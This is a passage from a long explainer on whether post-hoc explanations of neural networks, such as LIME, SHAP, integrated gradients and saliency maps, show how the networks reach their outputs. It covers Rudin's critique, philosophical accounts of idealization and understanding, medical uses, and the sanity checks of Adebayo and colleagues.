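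Rudin and colleagues also criticise ProPublica for assuming that the effect of age is linear, but ProPublica's published table divides defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). These bands are still crude, because the score falls by about 0.8 points between the ages of 25 and 45 on the curve Rudin and colleagues estimated, while ProPublica's regression assigns everyone in that range the same age effect. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger, so the regression may have attributed some of the effect of age to race.

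The case shows that a surrogate can depend on a feature the original model doesn't use, but it doesn't settle whether COMPAS is fair. ProPublica compared scores with outcomes, without using a surrogate, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45 per cent of those who were black and 23 per cent of those who were white. Rudin and colleagues reply that a model based on age alone would be just as unfair by this measure.

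COMPAS is also an odd example to use for deep networks. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says the documented formula would be interpretable if Northpointe published it in full. ProPublica could only study existing records, in which age, criminal history and race vary together. Someone with access to a model can change one input, keep the rest fixed and run it again. LIME does something close to this, so a feature the model ignores should get a weight near zero.

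The criticism that an explanation uses the wrong features applies mainly to surrogates fitted to existing records. It also applies to SHAP values under their original definition, which can give credit to a feature the model does not use. With images, there is also a mismatch because LIME scores patches of the photograph, while the network uses learned patterns such as edges and textures.

### The husky and the flute

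Rudin illustrates her third claim with a photograph of a Siberian husky and two heatmaps, one showing the evidence for the class "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The two heatmaps look essentially the same. A reader who saw only the first might be reassured because the network seems to rely on sensible parts of the picture, but the second supports an absurd label equally well. Rudin objects to the habit of publishing only the map for the correct label, because readers then can't tell whether the maps are the same for every class, which could happen even with a network that was always wrong.

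How often saliency maps look alike across classes depends on the method. Guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for two animals in one photograph, while Grad-CAM highlighted the right animal for each label. Rudin says that the maps are often similar because they tend to highlight edges, but her figure is a single example and she gives no count. Similar maps aren't necessarily wrong. In a picture with no flute, the flute score may depend on the same pixels as the husky score, perhaps in the opposite direction. A map of absolute values would hide that difference, which a map with positive and negative scores could show.

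Rudin's main point holds even if the maps separate the classes perfectly. Suppose the husky map highlights only the dog's eyes. The network might be responding to their pale colour, their outline or their contrast with the dark fur, or it might count the eyes only when it detects pointed ears. The same map is compatible with all of these. "Looking" is also a loose description, since the network processes every pixel and the map marks the ones that most affect the score.

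Knowing the location can still be enough to catch a fault. Rudin describes a medical network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identified the type of machine rather than anything about the patient's body. She concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this error. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) likewise write that such explanations are not always useless, because they sometimes reveal that a network misclassified an object by relying on a completely different part of the image. These explanations give good evidence of a problem when they highlight the wrong part of an image, but much weaker evidence that a network is using the right part sensibly.

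### Summaries of predictions

Rudin's fourth claim is partly about vocabulary. She calls many of these results useful, but would rename them "summaries of predictions", "summary statistics" or "trends". These names fit LIME and Shapley values almost literally, since LIME's weights are the coefficients of a regression on a sample of the model's outputs, and a Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between outputs. Integrated gradients are also averages, though of slopes. The names fit relevance propagation and Grad-CAM less well, because both use the values of internal neurons.

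However, a summary of predictions can show more than a correlation. ProPublica's regression described which defendants tended to get high scores. Covering part of a photograph and running the network again is an experiment, and it shows whether the score depends on that part. The result is still a summary, because the analyst reduces many outputs to one number for each feature, and very different functions can produce the same numbers.

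The people who design attribution methods hardly dispute this. Sundararajan and colleagues say that such work aims to understand a network's input-output behaviour, and they acknowledge at the end of their paper that it does not address how the features interact or what logic the network follows. The remaining disagreement is over whether an account that omits these things should be called an explanation.

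### Why some methods can't show the steps

Analysts can often improve a summary by running the model on more inputs or choosing a better baseline. A stronger criticism is that no amount of extra data will show how a network reached its output. This criticism follows from an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as a desirable property.

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, however differently the networks are built. The axiom of implementation invariance requires functionally equivalent networks to receive identical attributions. Training may produce different weights that give the same function, for instance because of different starting values, and Sundararajan and colleagues think it undesirable for the attributions to change as a result. Gradients, integrated gradients and LIME satisfy the axiom, and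 *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* adds SmoothGrad and SHAP.

The lender's OR function gives a small example. It outputs 1 if an applicant has a steady income (x₁), a long time at her address (x₂), or both. Here are two ways to compute it:

A: x₁ + x₂ − x₁ · x₂

B: 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)

Multiplying out the brackets in B gives 1 − (1 − x₁ − x₂ + x₁ · x₂), which simplifies to A. A and B therefore agree for every input, including fractions and negative numbers.

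The steps are different, though. For an applicant with both advantages, A adds 1 and 1 to get 2, multiplies 1 by 1 to get 1, and subtracts the product from the sum. B subtracts each input from 1 to get two zeros, multiplies them to get 0, and subtracts that from 1. In effect, A counts the points in her favour and corrects for double counting, while B checks whether both are missing.

The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂ for both A and B. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients and Shapley values give (½, ½) for both. Any other method that obeys the axiom must also give A and B identical scores, whatever the input and baseline. Anyone inferring the steps from those scores alone would therefore have to reach the same conclusion about A and B, and would be wrong about at least one of them.

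This limit is stricter than the one in the comparison of AND, OR and the average, where the functions had the same scores at one input but a few more runs of the model would have distinguished them. A and B always give the same output, so no number of runs can distinguish them.

The difference between A and B doesn't matter to the applicant, because both give the same answer to any question about what would have happened if her circumstances had been different. It could matter a great deal to an engineer. If a fault made the multiplication step return 0 every time, A would still give 0 to someone with neither advantage, but would give 2 to someone with both. B would give 1 to everyone, including someone with neither.

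The argument applies only to networks that give exactly the same outputs for every input, which separately trained networks rarely do. The Clock and Pizza networks, for example, chose the same answers but scored them with different strengths. An attribution method could detect such differences without violating the axiom, though they would still be only indirect evidence of how the networks computed their answers.

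Relevance propagation breaks the axiom, so it might seem to avoid the problem. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner values of networks f and g differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then both output 0, so the networks compute the same function. For the input (3, 1), both output 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) assign 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in each network.

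Relevance propagation divides the output in proportion to what each neuron contributed to the final sum. In f, the contributions are 3 and −1, which add up to 2, so the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the network has already subtracted 1 from x₁, so the contributions and the scores are both 2 and −1. The scores differ because the two networks compute the output in different steps.

Even so, the scores don't show what those steps were. A third network, ReLU(⅔x₁ − x₂), also outputs 1 for the input (3, 1) and gets the scores 2 and −1, although it shrinks x₁ by a third and never subtracts a constant. Relevance propagation uses the network's internal values, but it returns only one number per input feature, and many different computations can produce the same numbers.

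### The charge of "fool's gold" in medicine

Two groups of researchers applied the criticism to medicine in 2021, when lawmakers were moving towards requiring explanations for black-box decisions. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues repeat the argument that a simple approximation of a black box cannot be perfect. They add that the reasons drawn from it may not be the actual reasons for the prediction, or even causally related to those reasons. They call the apparent benefit "fool's gold" because doctors would learn little about how the model works but feel that they understood it. Their term for this is "ersatz understanding".

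Babic and colleagues add a claim about people to Rudin's claims about methods. Even a true attribution could do harm if a doctor took it for the model's reasoning. They support this claim by citing known human weaknesses, such as building misleading stories out of fragments and deferring too much to automated systems, but they don't test it with an experiment of their own.

Critics also raise practical objections. Changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, which would give a doctor good reason to doubt the tool. After a harmful mistake, investigators would have to work from approximations of what the model did. If the system had several black-box components, they would have to piece together a partial explanation of each. A legal requirement for explanations could push developers towards models that are easy to approximate but less accurate at tasks such as image recognition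 or genetic analysis.

Babic and colleagues would rather regulators focus on whether a device is safe and effective, using well-designed clinical trials for at least some of the riskier ones. They compare this to prescribing, where many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug but can reasonably rely on its approval. But for decisions about fairness, such as who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model even if it were less accurate. They also accept that approximations may help researchers generate hypotheses to test.

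Ghassemi and colleagues also criticised the use of post-hoc explanations in medicine. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) attributes to the critics the further point that knowing how a model reached its output doesn't show that a doctor ought to accept it. A perfectly described procedure can still give the wrong diagnosis. As Hatherley and colleagues note, this is a limit on explanations in general, so it would apply even to one that reproduced every step of the computation.

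According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a 2023 paper by Babic and Cohen extends the "fool's gold" charge to law and policy. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) still lists limited fidelity to the model's logic among the failings of post-hoc methods. Hatherley and colleagues deny that an explanation must reproduce a model's reasoning to improve anyone's understanding, but they don't argue that post-hoc explanations do reproduce it.

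## Can an explanation that leaves out the process still give understanding?

Critics who call post-hoc explanations rationalizations assume that an explanation can't do much to help people understand a network if it misdescribes how the network works. In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher stated this assumption as a premise and rejected it. His reply draws on the philosophy of science, where philosophers have long asked how physicists and biologists learn so much from models they know to be false.

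### The rationalization objection

Fleisher's version of the objection has three premises:

1. The explanation is a model that computes a different function from the network's.
2. The explanation is imperfectly faithful, so its output sometimes differs from the network's.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't give a significant degree of understanding.

If all three claims are true, post-hoc explanations probably don't give users significant understanding. This conclusion is milder than Babic and colleagues' charge of "ersatz understanding", because users may still learn a little. Fleisher thinks the milder version is the stronger argument, since its premises are easier to defend and its conclusion would still show that the methods can't serve their purpose.

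Fleisher accepts the first two premises. LIME's linear model is very different from a deep network, and a surrogate that always agreed with the network would make the network unnecessary, as Rudin argued. As worded, the two premises overlap, since models that compute different functions must disagree somewhere, but Fleisher's defence of the first shows he also means that the two models work differently inside. Both premises apply better to surrogates than to gradients, but the third applies more widely, because every attribution method leaves out the network's steps.

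To reject the third premise, Fleisher relies on an account in which a person understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information. A causal pattern is the kind of regularity that experiments reveal, where changing one thing while holding the rest fixed predictably changes another. It can have exceptions, and it needn't include every cause. A rejected loan applicant who knows that she would have been approved with a slightly higher income has grasped one such pattern, even if she knows nothing about neural networks.

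Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. Students who learn Newton's mechanics understand something about why objects fall, although physicists now have a more accurate theory.

### Falsehoods that help

An idealization is a deliberate falsehood in a model or theory that makes the thing represented easier to understand. Philosophers' favourite example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The model behind the ideal gas law treats molecules as tiny spheres that take up almost no space and never attract each other, which isn't true of any real gas. The van der Waals equation corrects for the molecules' size and attraction, so it is more accurate but harder to use. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 100 °C in a 30-litre container, the two equations give pressures about a quarter of one per cent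 apart. In a half-litre container, where the molecules are crowded together, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 16 per cent higher than the van der Waals equation does. Physicists know roughly where the simple law stops working, so it doesn't mislead them.

Fleisher argues that idealizations, including LIME's, help us understand in several ways. Most obviously, they make a model simple enough to follow. A person could work through LIME's linear equation by hand, given some time.

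Idealizations can also show what doesn't matter. The ideal gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, which shows that physicists can ignore that attraction. Similarly, LIME greys out the patches of a photograph that made little difference to the label.

Scientists sometimes leave out causes that matter so that one pattern stands out. For example, biologists explain how vampire bats could evolve to share blood with hungry neighbours by modelling the sharing as a repeated game between two bats. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction both affect evolution, but including them would obscure the long-term benefit of returning favours. LIME similarly gives less weight to large changes to the input. Fleisher thinks this suits a borrower because she is more likely to manage a small rise in income than an enormous change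 in her debts.

Fleisher treats these benefits as evidence, but not proof, that a falsehood is an idealization, because it is easy to invent a simple model that is just wrong. As with a scientific model, there must also be reason to trust a surrogate, such as good predictions. He concedes that LIME and SHAP often pick out different features as the most important, and that successful uses may be rare now. He concludes only that nothing rules out significant understanding in principle.

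One weakness in the analogy is that a zero can mean either that a factor makes hardly any difference, as in the gas law, or that it does make a difference but the biologist has chosen to set it aside, as in the bat model. The scientists know which meaning applies, but someone looking at a greyed-out patch can't tell whether the network ignores that patch or LIME has missed what the network does with it.

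### Sparing the difference-makers

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees with Fleisher that falsehood is not a fault in itself, but asks for a way to separate good distortions from deceptive ones. She compares the gas law with a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021 to measure the spread of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This assumption put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed it.

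Sullivan uses the philosopher Michael Strevens's theory of idealization to explain the contrast. A difference-maker is a factor that changes the outcome. In what Strevens calls minimalist idealization, a scientist looks for the smallest set of difference-makers that still produces the outcome, and distorts only the other factors. The distance that nitrogen travels makes a difference to who causes the pollution, so the Dutch model was wrong to distort it.

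The gas law passes this test, and physicists can check that it does by deriving a more exact equation from statistical mechanics. That equation adds a series of terms for the interactions between molecules, which shrink almost to nothing at low pressure and high temperature.

Sullivan applies the same scrutiny to explanations of networks. In this framework, an assessor first settles what the explanation is for, then which kind of idealization it uses and what justifies that kind. The assessor next chooses a rule that the explanation must satisfy, and finally checks whether the people who receive it understand its purpose and limits. An explanation can fail at any of these steps, or because the steps don't fit together.

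As a working hypothesis, she assumes that post-hoc methods aim at minimalist idealization, and she suggests rules for testing whether they achieve it. Let b be the network and e the explanation model:

map: e(x) = b(x) for every input x

elimination: b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of features in Iₑ

X is the set of all input features, and Iₑ contains those that the explanation marks as irrelevant. The map rule requires the explanation to always give the same output as the network. The elimination rule requires the network's decision to stay the same when an analyst removes any or all of the features in Iₑ. A more lenient option, prob, requires a rule to hold only with a probability above some threshold.

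The lender's OR model, which requires only one of the applicant's two advantages, shows how an explanation can fail the elimination rule. If LIME counts only the copies closest to her application, it marks both features as irrelevant. Removing either one does leave the decision unchanged, but removing both turns approval into refusal, so LIME is wrong about the pair.

Sullivan concludes that the leading feature-importance methods often fail as minimalist idealizations. For the map rule, she cites a test in which the best method's agreement with the black box only approached 85 per cent, and LIME often scored lower. She knew of no experiment that tested the elimination rule directly. As indirect evidence, she notes that other researchers made LIME and SHAP hide the feature that mattered most to a classifier, and that small changes to an input can greatly change its explanation.

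This evidence is weaker for the elimination rule than for the map rule. A classifier built to fool LIME shows that LIME can fail, but not how often it fails on ordinary networks. The map rule may be too strict. The ideal gas law would fail an equivalent test because it gives the wrong pressure for a dense gas, and Rudin's argument implies that no understandable surrogate for a true black box could pass. Elimination is the fairer rule because an analyst can apply it to one decision at a time. It still requires choosing a baseline, and if the list of supposedly irrelevant features is long, there are far too many sets of them to check.

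### Counterfactual explanations

Sullivan also applies her framework to counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if her income had been £3,000 higher. Supporters say such a statement can't be false, because it comes from running the model. Sullivan replies that the method still has to choose a few changes from a very large number, and the choice can leave out difference-makers.

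Whether an omission matters depends on the explanation's purpose. If the purpose is recourse, meaning advice on how to get a better decision next time, the explanation should mention only things a loan applicant can change. But if her sex was the factor that most affected the decision, good advice would leave it out, and an applicant who mistook the advice for the reason she was refused would never learn of the discrimination. The omission is acceptable as long as the lender presents the explanation as advice.

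Recourse also depends on facts outside the model. If the model treats income and time in the current job as independent, an explanation of it may do the same. But a woman who changes jobs to raise her income also resets her time in the job to zero, so advice to raise her income while keeping her time in the job may be useless. Sullivan thinks good advice needs a causal model of how such features affect each other. She cites a survey which found that most research on recourse doesn't aim for one.

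### Can several flawed models help?

Sullivan's main remedy is to stop expecting one explanation to capture all the difference-makers. Chemists use two models of chemical bonds with contradictory assumptions because each has strengths the other lacks. An analyst could likewise run LIME, SHAP and a counterfactual method on the same decision and compare the results. This would make deception harder, since attacks designed for LIME didn't work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME.

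If several explanations are used together, someone still has to decide how to weigh them when they conflict, and seeing them all at once can confuse people. Sullivan therefore expects this approach to work better for engineers who audit models than for the public. She also considers the possibility that post-hoc methods use a new kind of idealization, which distorts a network's general behaviour to focus on one case. Supporters of this view would have to explain why the distortion is legitimate, beyond giving it a new name.

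Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, agree with Fleisher that an explanation that leaves out the process can in principle give understanding, but they raise a deeper problem for the comparison with science. A scientist who simplifies a physical process knows what she has left out and roughly how much it matters. We don't know how a deep network transforms its input, so we can't say which features of that process a surrogate omits or when they might become important. Knoks and Raleigh also report that the philosopher Juan Durán draws a comparison with Ptolemy's astronomy, which accounted for the apparent backward motion of the planets but put the Earth at the centre.

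This is the critics' best reply to Fleisher, but it applies more strongly to the network's steps than to its behaviour. Unlike an astronomer studying planets, an engineer can run a network on as many altered inputs as she likes. She can therefore use the elimination rule to check whether the features that LIME marked as irrelevant really are. Because that test uses only inputs and outputs, passing it can justify trusting a surrogate as an account of what the output depends on, but not of the process.

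### Accurate or comprehensible

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, describe the problem as a dilemma about factivity, the requirement that explanation or understanding rest on truths. Many theories of explanation include this requirement. Phlogiston, for example, doesn't explain why wood burns, because it doesn't exist. But many deep networks are so complicated that people can understand them only through simplified accounts, which are partly false. An explanation of such a network therefore seems to be either too complicated to use or untrue.

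Beisbart and Räz's solution is to require truth of explanations but not of understanding. On this view, LIME's linear model doesn't explain the network's output, and there will be no real explanation until someone finds a true account of how the network works. Until then, the linear model can still give moderate understanding. The user may not have to believe anything false, if she knows where the model goes wrong and doesn't take it literally. Beisbart and Räz acknowledge that this solution isn't available to philosophers who think that understanding something just means knowing an explanation of it, or coming close to knowing one.

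It also requires users to know where the surrogate goes wrong, and Knoks and Raleigh say this knowledge is missing. LIME can report how well its linear model fits the altered copies, but that single measure doesn't show which patches the model gets wrong.

The dilemma is less serious for methods that don't build a surrogate. For example, the explanation "Covering the dog's face lowers the score for 'Pomeranian'" is true and easy to follow, though a user may need to know more.

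### Páez on surrogates

Páez goes further than Beisbart and Räz in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), arguing that opaque models cannot be explained in the traditional, factive sense and that researchers should aim for understanding instead. A surrogate can provide understanding without being literally true, just as an underground map helps passengers although it distorts the distances between stations. He expects the surrogate to match the original model as closely as possible, have clearly stated limits and suit its intended users.

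Páez argues that understanding inputs and outputs is not enough. He contrasts this functional understanding with a grasp of how the parts of a system depend on each other. Settling for functional understanding means, in his words, "to embrace the black box" and trust it like an oracle. A model may have learned patterns that hold in past data but not in future data, and no one can tell this from its record of accuracy. Páez adds that if a model causes harm, no one can assign responsibility without knowing why it gave the harmful output.

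In a later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez says that someone understands a system if she can successfully use what she knows about it, for instance to work out what would have happened if things had been different. An advantage of this view is that researchers can test it. Páez prefers surrogates for the whole model, such as small decision trees, to local explanations. A user can follow the other branches of a tree to see what would have led to a different result, while a saliency map shows her which features mattered but not why.

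This preference has problems. A decision tree fitted to a network's outputs has parts that depend on each other, but the network may have no parts like them. Páez himself describes the similarity between a surrogate and its target as functional, which brings him close to the kind of understanding he had found inadequate.

One of his main examples also supports Rudin's position more than his own. The example is a short list of if-then rules for predicting strokes, which performed about as well as more complicated methods trained on the same data. The researchers fitted the list directly to patient records, so it isn't a surrogate for another model. If it predicts strokes that well, doctors could use it instead of a black box.

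Rules also don't always pass Páez's own test. In an experiment he cites, rules helped participants identify which factor had decided a system's advice, but didn't help them predict its advice in new situations.

### A source of hypotheses for science

Scientists often care less about the network than about what it was trained on. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that critics therefore judge scientific uses of post-hoc explanations by the wrong standard. For Oh, the standard should be whether an explanation leads to knowledge about the world, even if it represents the network imperfectly. Oh's defence rests on two ideas. "Mediated understanding" means that knowledge comes from combining the explanation with expertise and experiments, since the explanation can't supply it alone. "Bounded factivity" means that researchers claim truth only within limits they state openly.

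Oh's example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on images of pancreas tissue and used several post-hoc methods to see what the networks relied on. Doctors usually associate the disease with beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied more on two other types of cell and on nerve tissue. The explanations also pointed to fat cells, so the researchers measured how far these were from the islets, the clusters of cells that produce hormones. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that the islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes.

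The study shows that post-hoc explanations can suggest good hypotheses, which Babic and colleagues had already accepted. It doesn't show that the explanations were faithful, because the evidence about fat cells comes from the measurements, and a misleading heatmap could also have led someone to measure the right thing by luck. *Put it to the Test* similarly claims only that these methods can help produce genuine scientific understanding when researchers embed them suitably in the scientific process.

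Scientists can test a hypothesis, for example by measuring tissue, and discard it if it fails, but a refused borrower has no comparable test and often no access to the lender's model. Oh limits the argument to scientific uses of models that researchers can access, and acknowledges that the argument relies mainly on one case. Oh also leaves open how to measure whether an explanation has stayed within its bounds.

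### Is functional understanding enough for doctors?

Hatherley and colleagues defend the functional understanding that Páez considers too limited. They argue that a doctor who can predict how a change in a patient's data would affect a model's output has some causal understanding of the model, even if she doesn't know the network's internal steps. She can use that understanding to decide how much weight to give the output and to explain her decision to the patient. They also cite studies in which explanations improved people's decisions or their ability to predict a model's output, and others in which explanations did harm.

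Their second argument is that we don't hold people to a higher standard. Experts often give explanations that don't match the mental process behind their judgements, and we rely on them anyway. The comparison is limited because a doctor can question a colleague further and may know from years of experience when to trust her. Graff, in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, also rejects the suggestion that post-hoc methods show a model's reasons for its classifications, and reasons are what we usually want from a colleague.

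Hatherley and colleagues add that a good justification needn't be the actual reason for a decision. They imagine a manager who turns down a proposal because it threatens her own role, but says there is no money for it. If there is in fact no money, that is still a good reason to turn it down. They suggest that a doctor could likewise justify relying on a model by combining a post-hoc explanation with other evidence, such as how the model was designed and how reliable it has been.

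They themselves point out the flaw in the manager's answer, which is that she would still say no if the money arrived. Anyone who acted on her stated reason would waste their time. Similarly, a doctor might believe that a network had responded to a shadow on the lung when it had really responded to the type of X-ray machine. She would then expect a different output for a patient without the shadow and might not get one. Functional understanding could be enough for the doctor's purposes, but only if the explanation is right about what the output depends on.

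### Which dependencies does a user need?

Fleisher, Sullivan, Páez, and Hatherley and colleagues disagree about a great deal, but they all tie understanding to what would happen if something changed. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, defines an explanation as a generalization that shows what happens in counterfactual cases, and considers it better if it is more accurate or covers more cases. Judging attributions by this standard requires evidence about whether they preserve the dependencies that a particular user needs.

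An auditor may only want to know whether a lender's model uses age at all. If integrated gradients give age a nonzero score, the output depends on age somewhere between the baseline and the applicant. A score of zero doesn't show that the model ignores age, because positive and negative effects can cancel out.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values gave the applicant's income and her years at the address ½ each, whether the lender's model combined them with AND or OR. These scores pass the elimination rule for both models because they mark neither feature as irrelevant. But the applicant also needs to know whether she would have got the loan without the long residence, and the scores don't tell her. An engineer looking for a faulty multiplication inside the model needs to know about the internal steps, which no score for an input feature can show.

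Auditors, applicants and doctors all need explanations that at least vary with what the model has learned. If a saliency map looks the same after someone replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, it can't show what the trained network's decisions depend on.

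## Do saliency maps depend on what the network has learned?

If a saliency map stays the same when the network's weights are replaced with random ones, it shows nothing about what the network has learned, however plausible it looks.

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea and called them sanity checks. Most later work in the area either uses the tests or disputes them. The tests are attractive because they don't need a correct map for comparison, and nobody knows what one would look like for a deep network.

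### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a saliency map depends on the network's learned weights. They drew the map for a trained network, replaced the weights of the last layer with small random numbers, and drew it again for the same image. They then randomised the layer below as well, and so on until no learned weights remained. They also randomised one layer at a time, keeping the others as trained, to see which layers a map depends on.

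For the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network of the same design. Such a network can only memorise its training images. They trained it until it gave the assigned label for more than 95 per cent of those images, though it did no better than guessing on new ones. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels, it shows nothing about how images relate to their labels. For example, if a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same map of a CT scan as one trained on the correct diagnoses, that map could not explain the correct diagnosis.

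Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3 in 17 stages. Inception v3 is a large classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They also trained small networks, with and without convolutional layers, on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits and the Fashion MNIST dataset of clothing pictures.

They compared maps by eye and with four measures. Two were versions of Spearman rank correlation, which ranks each map's pixels by score and compares the rankings, giving 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. One version used signed scores, and the other used absolute values, which ignore whether a pixel counts for or against the class. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the two maps for brightness, contrast and pattern. The fourth compares the directions of edges. When they compared real maps with random noise,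 all four measures were very close to 0.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM heatmap. Randomizing the weights hardly changed their maps on any of the networks. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones, where the guided backpropagation map for a trained network was almost indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights. Shuffling the labels did change the guided backpropagation maps, but most of the digit still had positive scores, so a viewer could easily have accepted the maps.

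Grad-CAM's pass depends partly on how similarity is measured. Measured by SSIM, its maps for the Inception network stayed as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's maps did, and more similar than those of the other methods. This may be because Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid into a smooth heatmap, and smooth patches look alike even when the hot spots have moved.

### Outlines without signs

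Maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the shape of a bird after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation of their absolute values stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers had random weights.

Both methods multiply by the input, which explains the split. With random weights and a black baseline, the score of pixel i is roughly

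xᵢ · rᵢ

where rᵢ is a random number. Bright pixels tend to get large scores, so the image shows through. Whether a score is positive or negative is a matter of chance. If the map shows only absolute values, it leaves out the very part that training would have determined.

In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the designers of integrated gradients, had already made this point about an earlier version of the study. They point out that nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image is black. Those pixels score 0 for any network, and shared zeros push up the rank correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers have a correlation above 0.8 even if only half their entries are shared zeros.

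When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the pixels that weren't black, the correlation of absolute values dropped to about 0.4 and stayed there. Chance would produce the same result, since multiplying the same digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives a correlation of about 0.42. When they kept the signs and included all pixels, the correlation fell to 0. They conclude only that the experiment hadn't shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy.

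Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, removed the multiplication by the input, leaving only the averaged gradient. The maps for an Inception network then looked random after the first few stages of randomization, and SSIM was about half what it had been with the multiplication. For a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, randomization changed the scores whether or not they were multiplied by the input. The ghostly outline is therefore mainly a problem with images, because a word enters a language model as a long list of numbers whose positive and negative scores largely cancel when added together.

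### A map made without a network

An edge detector is a program that marks sharp changes in brightness in an image, using no training data and no classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs, and the maps from guided backpropagation looked strikingly similar to it. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird and the label "bird" may well assume that the network chose the label because of the outline.

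Adebayo and colleagues used a very small network to show how edges can appear in a saliency map. The network slides a single three-by-three-pixel detector across the image, passes each result through a ReLU and adds up the outputs. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. In a plain area of the image, they are usually all active or all inactive, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge appears on the map even if the detector's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks, but they don't prove it.

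Guided backpropagation's maps stay the same when the network's weights change. This is stronger evidence against the method than the maps' resemblance to edge maps, because a network might really rely on edges.

### Why some methods ignore the weights

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) argues that guided backpropagation partially reconstructs the image, and that this reconstruction is unrelated to the network's decision. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extends the result to several related methods. It proves that the map is approximately the image for a network with one layer of very many neurons and random weights.

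A ReLU neuron is active only if multiplying its weights by the image's pixels and adding up the results gives a positive number, which means the weights resemble the image at least slightly. Guided backpropagation adds together the weight patterns of the active neurons that receive a positive signal from the layer above. Each pattern resembles the image only slightly, but over many neurons the resemblances add up and the rest cancels out, so the map looks like the image. The ordinary gradient adds some patterns and subtracts others, so the resemblances cancel too and the map looks like noise.

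A different mechanism affects relevance propagation when the rule shares relevance only among positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) proves that, under mild conditions, the product of enough such matrices gives the same pattern for any input, and only the overall strength varies. The last layers, which determine the label, therefore have almost no effect on the map. For one photograph, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical.

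Sixt and colleagues tested eight methods that modify the backward pass, and only one, DeepLIFT, did not ignore the later layers. DeepLIFT passes back differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. The basic rule for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also keeps negative contributions and does not ignore the later layers. Knowing that an analyst used LRP, but not which rule, is therefore not enough to tell whether the map depends on the whole network.

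### Is the test fair?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but argue that the original tasks made some methods look worse than they are. An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background. A trained network relies on the digit, and an untrained one has little else to respond to, so the correct maps might look much the same. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single object near the centre.

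They therefore designed tasks for which the correct maps should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell the cut digits from the whole ones. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. They also placed pairs of small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always took the label from the same group of five classes. The network trained on these pairs was about 77 per cent accurate.

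Guided backpropagation also passed on these tasks. For the pair with the espresso, its map covered both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. The evidence is example images without similarity scores, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what the network has learned.

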